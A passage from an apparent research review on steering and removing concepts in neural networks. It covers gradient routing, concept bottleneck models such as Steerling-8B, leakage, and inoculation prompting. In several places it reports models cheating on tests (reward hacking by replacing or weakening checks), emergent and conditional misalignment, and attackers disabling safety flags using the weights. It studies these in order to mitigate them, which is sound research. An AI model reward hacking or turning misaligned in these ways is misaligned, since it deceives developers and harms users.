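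The table shows the most selective of the best models from 60 runs of each design, so a typical run would do worse. Suppression was consistently selective, but permanent removal varied more. Similarity to red explained 0.95 ± 0.02 of the variation in damage for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for removal. Toxicity would also be a harder concept than red, because people disagree about what counts as toxic. In a transformer, information can reach later layers without passing through the anchored layer, and Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether a concept could bypass its anchor that way.

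### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Flags and anchors add a loss that pulls hidden values towards a target. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) instead controls which parts of the network learn from each example. Training normally computes a gradient for each example, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing blocks part of that gradient, so that labelled examples change only the chosen part of the network.

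Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that training on the word "California" could update the middle layers only through the first number of the hidden state. Raising that number at run time made the model write about California. The number also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although the restriction did not apply to those words. The concept was broader than its label, which helps if the label misses some cases but makes precise control harder.

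Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer and divides the training text into three groups:

- When the label says that the concept is present, the whole model processes the text, but only the reserved weights change.
- When the label says that the concept is absent, the reserved weights are zero while the model processes the text, so the other weights have to manage without them.
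- When the text has no label, training proceeds as usual.

After training, a developer can keep the reserved weights or set them to zero to remove the concept.

### Absorption

If every relevant text were labelled, a developer who wanted to remove a concept could delete those texts before training. The case for gradient routing therefore depends on how it handles relevant texts that are unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved weights absorb what the model learns from these texts, because training on labelled text first builds useful features in those weights. The features then help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

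A small example shows why. Suppose a prediction is the sum of a contribution r from the reserved weights and a contribution w from the others, and the correct value is 1. If training minimises squared error, then

change in w is proportional to 1 − r − w

When the reserved weights already contribute 0.9, the first change in w is a tenth as large as when both contributions start at zero, so a second copy forms much more slowly.

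Tying a label to reserved weights works only if those weights are active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, which passes labelled and unlabelled text through separate modules. They tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a model trained on children's stories. When some of the stories about forests and trees lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at other stories. Deleting the DEMix module for labelled text did not help, because the other module had learned the subject from the unlabelled stories.

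Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text gets past the reserved weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved weights for Spanish, and withheld the label from part of the Spanish text. They defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After Shilov and colleagues zeroed the reserved weights, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two counts, called leakage, was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. Filtering would have a leakage of 1 by definition, since an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

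They also checked which weights unlabelled text would change if nothing were blocked. Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights changed by similar amounts for both languages, so the size of the changes does not fully explain the low leakage.

### When the labels have a blind spot

In the Spanish experiment, labels were missing at random. A toxicity classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of abuse, such as polite threats. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested labels with this kind of gap in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their concept was reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by a method the developers did not intend.

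Ward and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on number puzzles. The model submitted each solution with a test for checking it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, dropping a rule from the test, or changing the puzzle. A detector caught only the first kind of cheating. When Ward and colleagues penalised detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but dropped a rule from it in about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed detected cheating to a removable module and deleted the module after training, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. The share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

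This result is not good evidence of absorption, because the module had almost no unlabelled cheating to absorb. The model already got the maximum score by replacing the test, so the undetected kinds of cheating could add little to its score and never became common in training.

A second experiment used a fixed set of examples, which rules out that explanation. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding tasks in which half of the examples contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of those. After they deleted the module, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained only on honest examples cheated about 30% of the time, and one trained with the same modules but without routing cheated about 80% of the time. They ran each method once, and the missing labels were again random. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence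 for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on small models, the gradients did not separate between modules as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

### Deleting the concept and teaching it again

If a model stores a concept in only one location, deleting that location should leave little of the concept to recover. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, removed biology in several ways, and then retrained each model on text that was half biology. They counted the steps each model took to predict biology as well as an ordinary model.

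| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| SGTM, with the reserved weights deleted | 350 |

RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its hidden states on an unwanted subject. After RMU, the model relearned biology quickly, which suggests that it still had much of the knowledge. SGTM produced a model close to one that had never been taught the subject, and it kept more related knowledge than the stricter filter did. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on other subjects.

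Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several concepts and larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained one model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as training a new model without that subject. When only part of the text had labels, their method removed much more knowledge of the subject than filtering did.

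All of these models except those of Ward and colleagues learned the concept with routing in place from the start. A finished model already contains copies of the concept. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The researchers added eight experts to every layer, copied from those most specific to hazardous text, and weakened the originals. They then trained only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on ordinary text.

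The table shows one model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%.

| Stage, for the Intern-S2 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% |
| After moving the knowledge | 79.4% |
| With as many randomly chosen old experts deleted | 78.9% |
| With the new experts deleted | 64.3% |
| With the new experts deleted and RMU applied | 29.6% |

Deleting the new experts removed far more hazardous knowledge than deleting random ones, so the location mattered. But without the new experts, the model still answered 64.3% of the questions correctly, which means that most of the knowledge was also stored elsewhere. Jin and colleagues had kept the attention layers fixed while moving the knowledge, so training could not weaken any copies there.

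The combined method withstood fine-tuning better than RMU alone. Jin and colleagues restored the new experts, fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and deleted the experts again. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0% with the combined method and from 37.4% to 82.0% with RMU alone. On another model, Qwen3.5, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with the combined method and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone.

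The formula for absorption shows why a new copy of a concept forms slowly when another part of the network already supplies it. It also helps explain why old copies can persist. Once the error is zero, nothing changes, so an existing copy stays unless its space is used for something else. Ye and Cui argue that the copies wear away because space is limited. Perplexity rose as they reserved more dimensions, which is consistent with this, but they did not test it directly, for example by comparing models with wider and narrower hidden states.

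### Easier to edit

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, come closest to a matched comparison of how easy the models are to edit. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia articles, applying SGTM for biology during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Using SGTM for more of the training moved the hidden states for biology further from those for other subjects.

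Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved weights in place and removed biology knowledge with three general methods, without using any information about where it was stored. For the same amount of forgetting, models that used SGTM for at least 60% of training lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. Labels that determine where a concept is stored can therefore make it easier to edit, even for someone who doesn't know the location. But the experiment tested knowledge removal, and steering may not benefit as much.

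### A single point of failure

A concept stored in only one place is also easier to destroy by accident. The deletion experiments measure how much a model depends on that one place, although they were designed to show that removal works. In the Intern-S2 model, deleting the new experts lowered the hazardous biology score by 15.1 points, while deleting the same number of random experts lowered it by 0.5.

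The damage can also spread beyond the labelled concept. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about virology to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. When they zeroed those units, the loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the damage to ordinary text. Ward and colleagues found a similar problem in six small test environments. They normally switched off the removable module for part of training. When they skipped this step, deleting the module brought performance on the intended task close to zero in two of the environments. Both this step and SGTM's rule for text without the concept protect everything except the concept itself, which still has only one location.

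Fraser and Wielopolski measured the risk in their colour networks, where cyan disappeared along with red. Ye and Cui only imply it, through probes that show weaker copies and examples in which the model follows a wrong flag over the user's request. They did not count how often a wrong flag spoils an answer.

None of these studies tested how often the single location fails by accident or under attack. A toxicity flag might miss new slang, drift during later fine-tuning, or respond to a prompt written to flip it. To compare the effects of such errors, researchers would need to fine-tune a second model on the same text without flags, then introduce errors of equal size into both models' representations of toxicity. If the flagged model's behaviour changed more, the labels would have made it more brittle.

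A known location also helps attackers who have the weights, because they could switch off a safety-related flag without first searching for it. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that even after a concept is permanently removed, a neatly arranged network may keep traces that would help someone restore it, though they did not test such an attack.

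## Routing predictions through named concepts

A model with concept flags can still use the rest of its hidden state to make a prediction. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, first estimates a list of named concepts and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. Anyone who disagrees with an estimate can overwrite it and see how the prediction changes.

### Two losses and one correction

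Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, in work on images. To identify a bird, one part of the network estimates 112 attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and a second part works out the species from these attributes. Training minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss penalises wrong species and the concept loss penalises wrong attributes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that if λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network in which nothing trains the middle layer to match its names. Developers can also train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the true attributes rather than the first part's estimates.

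Suppose that a moderation system uses three concepts and removes a comment if its score exceeds 3 (the numbers are invented):

score = 2 × insult + 4 × threat − 3 × banter

For "I'll destroy you at chess tonight, you muppet", the system estimates 0.7 for insult, 0.9 for threat and 0.1 for banter. The score is 1.4 + 3.6 − 0.3 = 4.7, so the system removes the comment. A moderator who sees these values can set the threat value to 0, which lowers the score to 1.1 and keeps the comment. Researchers call such a correction a concept intervention. It needs no retraining, and the moderator can see from the weights why it worked.

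### From classifying to writing

A short list of concepts may be enough to decide whether to remove a comment, but it can't determine the next word. Knowing that a passage is an insult about football still leaves thousands of possible next words. Bottlenecks for generating text therefore add a second, unlabeled channel that carries everything the named concepts leave out.

The second, unnamed channel can hold another copy of a named concept, which creates a problem for steering. In CB-LLM, a 2025 language model with a few concepts such as sports news or positive sentiment, Sun and colleagues trained this channel so that a classifier could not recover the named concepts from it. This step improved steering. Ismail and colleagues built a protein language model with over 700 named concepts, most of them measurable properties of the protein. Changing a concept's value shifted the corresponding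 property about three times as much as their baselines did.

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, has far more concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. The results below come from Guide Labs' own tests, and the company has a commercial stake in them because it offers the model through its product Clarity.

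### Labelling the training text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs made the labels. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts. They added around 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. Nearly all the concepts are therefore topics, and toxicity is a marginal case. A smaller model then labelled all 1.5 trillion tokens of their text collection.

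People found the concept names sensible. In a blind test on 34 concepts, they saw words typical of each concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted. The automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. Whether the labels fit the passages is less certain. On the same scale, a language model gave the assigned labels an average of 2.94 for relevance, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

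Each label covers a whole passage without marking the words that express the concept. During training, the model estimates the concept at every masked token, meaning every token that it has to fill in, and combines the estimates:

probability for the passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Token estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single token with an estimate near 1 brings the result near 1, which is enough to match a positive label.

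The labels are also positive-only. The labelling process records the concepts it finds in a passage, but nobody confirms that the others are absent. The concept loss still counts every missing label as a zero, so if the labeller overlooks polite threats, Steerling-8B is trained to classify them as non-threats.

### Splitting a prediction exactly

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 masked tokens over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. Just before the output, it splits each hidden state into three parts:

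hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a vector, which the model multiplies by an estimate between 0 and 1 of how strongly the concept is present. Besides the labelled concepts, the model learns 101,196 unnamed ones without labels. The residual is whatever neither group of concepts accounts for.

The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token, called a logit, splits in the same way. If "goal" gets 1.5 from the concept of football, 0.5 from celebration, 1.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the residual, its logit is 3.4. The contributions add up exactly because Madsen and colleagues define the residual as the hidden state minus the other two parts. This would hold for any model and any list of concepts, even meaningless ones, so the split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts match their names.

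During training, one loss trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones miss, and another discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. In part of the training, the model also has to predict without the residual. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual altogether, but this reduced the model's abilities too much.

### Which metrics say something new

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability. They continued training the pretrained model on 150 billion tokens, a stage they call mid-training, and then tuned it to follow instructions.

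| Measure | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned | Did training target it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 | Yes |
| Share of the logit from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 | Indirectly |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 | Not in pretraining |

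The first two measures are training losses calculated on new passages. A good score shows that training did what it was set up to do on text of the same kind. Even that is hard to judge from a concept loss of 0.002. The labeller assigned about eight of more than 33,000 concepts to each passage in a held-out sample, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of about 8 in 33,000 would score about 0.0023.

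The third measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so 0.876 doesn't mean that named concepts account for 88% of a prediction. It also adds the absolute values of the contributions. If named concepts contribute +3 to a logit, unnamed ones −2 and the residual +1, the measure gives 5/6, although the first two contributions sum to only +1.

The fourth is the most informative. Madsen and colleagues list the tokens that a concept's vector makes more likely, and a language model rates how well they match the concept's name. In pretraining, the labels mark only which passages contain a concept, so nothing directly ties the vector for "academic publishers" to words like "paperback". The score of 3.73 is therefore evidence that the vectors took on the meaning of their labels. The later scores are weaker evidence, because mid-training included a loss that rewarded concepts for producing typical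 words.

### Steering with a concept's own vector

To steer Steerling-8B, a user adds the concept's vector to the hidden states of masked tokens, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. This is the same operation as with an ordinary steering vector, but the vector is one of the model's own weights, so nobody has to estimate it from examples. The software sets the strength separately for each concept:

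strength = target effect / largest effect of a unit vector on any token's logit

If a unit vector raises its most favoured token by 0.5 and the target is 10, the strength is 20.

A concept makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so suppressing it by subtracting its whole contribution also raises the likelihood of the second group. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept of academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. To avoid this, they subtract only the positive contributions.

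Nguyen (2026) reported the first published test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a post on the company's website. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised a concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. For suppression, Nguyen gave an example about a landlord dispute but no scores.

Madsen and colleagues later tested 72 concepts chosen at random. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 2 and their harmonic mean. The two rows for brief additional training come from matched runs of 10 billion tokens.

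| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Short further training, steering | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Short further training with steering practice, steering | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Final mid-trained model, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

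Labels and a bottleneck were not enough to make the pretrained model reliably steerable. It had labels from the start and a vector for every concept, but steering with those vectors worked less well overall than putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. For about a third of the concepts, no steering strength produced any sign of the concept. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which never added vectors to the hidden states.

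Mid-training on about 400 million tokens, with labels marking the individual words that express a concept, fixed part of this. The model was trained with the vector added at those words. One loss rewarded it for registering the concept and another for producing words typical of it. In the matched runs, training with the vector raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so most of the concept score's rise from 1.07 came from other parts of the mid-training. Benchmark scores barely changed.

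The final model's combined score of 1.15 is almost the same as the score from prompting the pretrained model. It is a harmonic mean of two averages, which can hide concepts that steering fails on. Taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging gives 0.96. These scores aren't comparable with those on AxBench, which also rates whether an answer follows the user's instruction.

None of these tests includes a steering vector computed from hidden states, which is the obvious alternative. Adding one would be easy, because Madsen and colleagues already trained models with and without the concept module on the same data for their scaling experiments. Steering both kinds of model with a difference-in-means vector would show whether labels and a bottleneck make a concept easier to control or only save the work of finding a direction.

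### What the bottleneck costs

The scaling experiments covered ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models at several sizes and compute budgets. Madsen and colleagues fitted curves of the form

loss = constant × compute^α

For left-to-right models, the exponent α was −0.060 without the concept module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. At these exponents, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 13% for left-to-right models and 11% for diffusion models without the module, and by 15% for both with it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale.

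The curves are probably steeper because the concept module's share of parameters shrinks as models grow, not because concepts help large models learn. The module makes up 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, which makes them unusually inefficient, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The models with concepts also covered only a thirtyfold range of compute, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. Still, one of the extrapolations predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows rapidly with scale, but they don't establish how much a bottleneck would raise the loss of a frontier model.

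All four interpretability measures improved with compute for both kinds of model. The match between names and tokens is again the most informative measure, because the small models had no steering practice. It improved mainly with the amount of training text, but it can fall during a single run. In Steerling-8B, it peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell to 3.73.

On seven benchmarks, the mid-trained model averaged 51.6%, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size, a relative gap of about 11%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction tuning, the gap widened to about 26% (33.6% against 45.4%), though on a somewhat different set of benchmarks and models. The bottleneck may cause some of this gap, but the models also differ in training data, compute and, in most cases, the use of diffusion. Measuring the bottleneck's share would require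 an eight-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues measured the concepts on held-out text from the same sources as the training data, labelled by the same process, and tested steering with a fixed, neutral prompt. They didn't test whether the concepts still work on other kinds of text. When instruction tuning moved the model from documents to conversations, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled, from 1.546 to 2.863. But this stage came with new concept labels, so it only shows how the model adapts to a change it is trained for.

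### When a value carries more than its name

Even in a small bottleneck with no unnamed channel, a concept's value can carry extra information. Suppose that a network has to tell from a photo whether a footballer plays for the Reds or the Blues, and its only concept is "young". Each team has equal numbers of young and older players, so an honest value would be no help and the network would be right half the time. But the value can be any number between 0 and 1, and joint training rewards the network for using the spare room:

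| Player | Value of "young" | Team the network infers |
|---|---|---|
| Older, Reds | 0.01 | Reds |
| Older, Blues | 0.20 | Blues |
| Young, Reds | 0.80 | Reds |
| Young, Blues | 0.99 | Blues |

If values above 0.5 count as young, the concept prediction is correct for every player. The network also names every team correctly, because the value also encodes the team. This is called leakage, and accuracy scores alone don't reveal it.

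Now the network misclassifies a young Reds player as older, giving the value 0.01, but still correctly predicts "Reds". A user notices the wrong age and sets the value to 1. The closest value the network has learned is 0.99, so correcting the age changes the prediction to "Blues", which is wrong. If the user supplied the true age for every player, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the learned value and the true concept reveal about the task:

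leakage = I(learned value; task) / H(task) − I(true concept; task) / H(task)

I and H stand for information and uncertainty, as in the formula for MANCELLE-3B's signal. A negative result counts as zero. The team is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. True age gives no information about the team, but the learned value fully determines it, so leakage is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. A similar score detects values that carry extra information about other concepts.

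Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that classified images of simple 3D shapes. The networks differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, and both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. When the researchers supplied the true values of all the concepts, the first network's task accuracy stayed perfect, while the second's fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

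They found four causes:

- Weak supervision. With a small λ, the network gains more from improving the task than it loses by distorting the concepts. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values harmed the task.
- Too much room in the value. A concept that is either true or false needs only two values. Probabilities allowed some leakage and unbounded scores allowed more. Networks limited to 0 and 1, with separately trained parts, had none.
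- Missing concepts. If the list lacks something the task depends on, like the shirt colour in the football example, the network puts it into the concepts it has. Leakage was higher with an incomplete list in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A second part that is too simple. If the right answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear layer can't express, the first part works out the combination and hides it in the values. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

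At least two of these apply to Steerling-8B, since its concept values are continuous and no list of topics fully determines a text. Its output layer is also linear. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the risk, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. As a safeguard, they replaced the model's estimates with the labels in part of pretraining, but they phased this out during mid-training. The unnamed channel should also help, because it can carry extra information that might otherwise leak into the named concepts. None of their four measures tests directly for leakage. A direct test would check whether the value of "sports" predicts the writer's gender better than the sports label does.

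### Corrections on noisy images

Because concept lists are often incomplete, many newer designs deliberately let extra information bypass the concepts. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by two vectors computed from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it's absent. Correcting a concept selects one of the two vectors, but both also carry other details of the image. Parisini and colleagues cite a result on the bird photographs, where removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts hardly affected accuracy, as evidence that such models rely heavily on these details.

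Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested how corrections affect accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. They trained models on clean images and added random black and white specks to the test images. An expert could still recognise the concepts, so the researchers supplied the true concept values in random order and tracked accuracy.

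With every concept corrected, plain bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the correct values had replaced all of the second part's input. Concept embedding models were still much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The noise had distorted the extra details in their vectors, and correcting the concepts could not repair those details. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

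On clean images, however, the extra information improves accuracy considerably. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available, a plain bottleneck identified 56.5% of the species, while a concept embedding model identified 74.4%. A developer who uses a plain bottleneck thus loses much of the accuracy on familiar data but gets corrections that still work when the data change.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, MixCEM, tries to provide both by reducing the extra information when the network is unsure:

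concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − uncertainty) × extra details from the image

The network's uncertainty about a concept runs from 0 to 1. When it gives the concept a probability of 0.5, uncertainty is 1 and the model drops the extra details. At a probability of 0.99, uncertainty is 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of them. On clean images, MixCEM identified 74.5% of the birds with the incomplete list, as many as the concept embedding model. On noisy images from an animal dataset with a tenth of its concepts, it was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate after corrections.

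Noise still reduced MixCEM's accuracy. With 5% noise and no corrections, it identified only 29.7% of the birds, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Its safeguard also works only if unfamiliar data make the network less certain. The noisy images did, but a moderation model might classify a threat in new slang as harmless with complete confidence, and the safeguard would then leave the extra details in place.

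All these tests used images. In Steerling-8B, information can bypass the named concepts through either the unnamed concepts or the residual. If unfamiliar text distorted either route, correcting a named concept wouldn't repair it. It is unknown how much this would matter, and nobody could realistically supply the true values of 33,000 concepts for every passage.

### Is some leakage worth having?

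*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. A model without leakage can be accurate only if its named concepts contain everything relevant to the task. They rarely do, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts will matter. For example, a network that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either leak or make mistakes.

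The football example shows how leakage can be harmless. Suppose the network has a separate, unnamed channel that learns to carry the shirt colour, and "young" now carries only age. Setting "young" to its true value leaves the shirt colour intact, so the prediction stays right. When the value of "young" also carried the shirt colour, correcting it erased that information and harmed the prediction. With black and white photos, the separate channel might fail too, and correcting the age would not help.

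According to Espinosa Zarlenga, a model with leakage can still be accurate and benefit from corrections if training also minimises the task loss with all concepts set to their true values. This teaches the network to use correct concepts well. MixCEM's training includes such a loss, calculated without the extra details.

Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with Parisini and colleagues partly about what a bottleneck is for. Parisini and colleagues want to trace every prediction to concepts that a person understands. A doctor can't do that if the value for "tumour grade" also encodes whether the cancer has spread, so the group advises against a bottleneck when the labelled concepts don't suffice for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the right answer even in a model without leakage, and that it is better to judge a model by whether its predictions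 are accurate and improve when people correct the concepts.

This second test is closer to what a developer needs for steering, but passing it on familiar data isn't enough because, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts, leakage can make corrections fail when the data shift. People also rarely correct every concept. A moderator might fix "threat" and leave the rest, and a network trained only with complete corrections may handle that mix of corrected and uncorrected concepts badly.

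In their work on noisy images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a standard for such partial corrections. Whatever subset of concepts a person corrects, the model should do at least as well as the best possible classifier given only those concepts. To prepare MixCEM for this, they set each concept to its true value with 25% probability during training. On noisy images, MixCEM met the standard on most datasets, but it fell short on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday objects and animals, and at some points on a set of celebrity faces. They suspect that errors in the concept labels caused both shortfalls.

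## Confining unwanted behaviour to a labelled context

Developers can also use a label to keep an unwanted trait out of a model's ordinary behaviour. They add a prompt to the training examples that show the trait, then leave that prompt out at run time. This often works well on ordinary questions, but other prompts can bring the trait back, including some that ask for the opposite.

### Inoculation prompting

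Suppose a developer wants a model to learn persuasive writing from forum replies, but many of the most persuasive replies are also abusive. Deleting them would leave too little to learn from. Inoculation prompting keeps the abusive replies and adds an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" to each training example. Unlike conditional training, it doesn't need a second label for good text or any label at run time.

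In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model, using 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried gave a lower harassment score than training without an instruction and then asking for politeness at run time. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive.

A separate paper with the same main title shows how selective the method can be. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish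 with almost no capitals.

Most later work applies the method to a more serious problem called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

Tan and colleagues found that training with a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheated on tasks, and the third expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still showed the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, when the prompt was removed, probably because it described malice and didn't mention code.

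Inoculation prompting can also preserve useful skills. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that all passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without picking up as much of this kind of cheating.

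### Why the prompt has to describe the trait

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. For a single token, the update that training makes to the token's score is proportional to

1 − P(token | prompt, earlier text)

Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 0.01 (the numbers are invented). Training on the insult then pushes the model towards it with a strength of 0.99, which is one minus that probability. If the prompt asks for abuse and raises the probability to 0.7, the push falls to 0.3. The reserved weights in gradient routing reduce the push on the other weights in a similar way.

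A meaningless prompt leaves the probability at 0.01, so the push stays at full strength. In the insecure code experiment, neither a random string nor a harmless description of a coding assistant prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one against using the programming language C#, worked much worse than requests for the unwanted behaviour. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four comparisons, one of them on toxicity. A developer can therefore screen candidate prompts before training, though this test failed on a base model that didn't follow the instructions.

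In principle, a model could associate the trait with a random string, since the string appears in every bad example. But if every training example contains the string, training never penalises the model for showing the trait without it. Tan and colleagues also built a dataset in which 6,000 requests for code contained a random string and were answered with insecure code, while 6,000 others had no string and were answered with secure code. A model trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers when the string was present and behaved well otherwise. A meaningless label can therefore confine a trait, provided that training also includes examples of good behaviour without the label.

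A label can also acquire its meaning before inoculation. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. Using "You are Bob" as the training prompt suppressed Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" suppressed capitals less well than explicitly asking for capitals.

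Small changes in wording also matter. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues noticed that their inoculated models could still misbehave under some prompts, including "You write secure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models on misaligned examples, applied one of several remedies, and asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without cues that resembled the training data. Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only with such cues.

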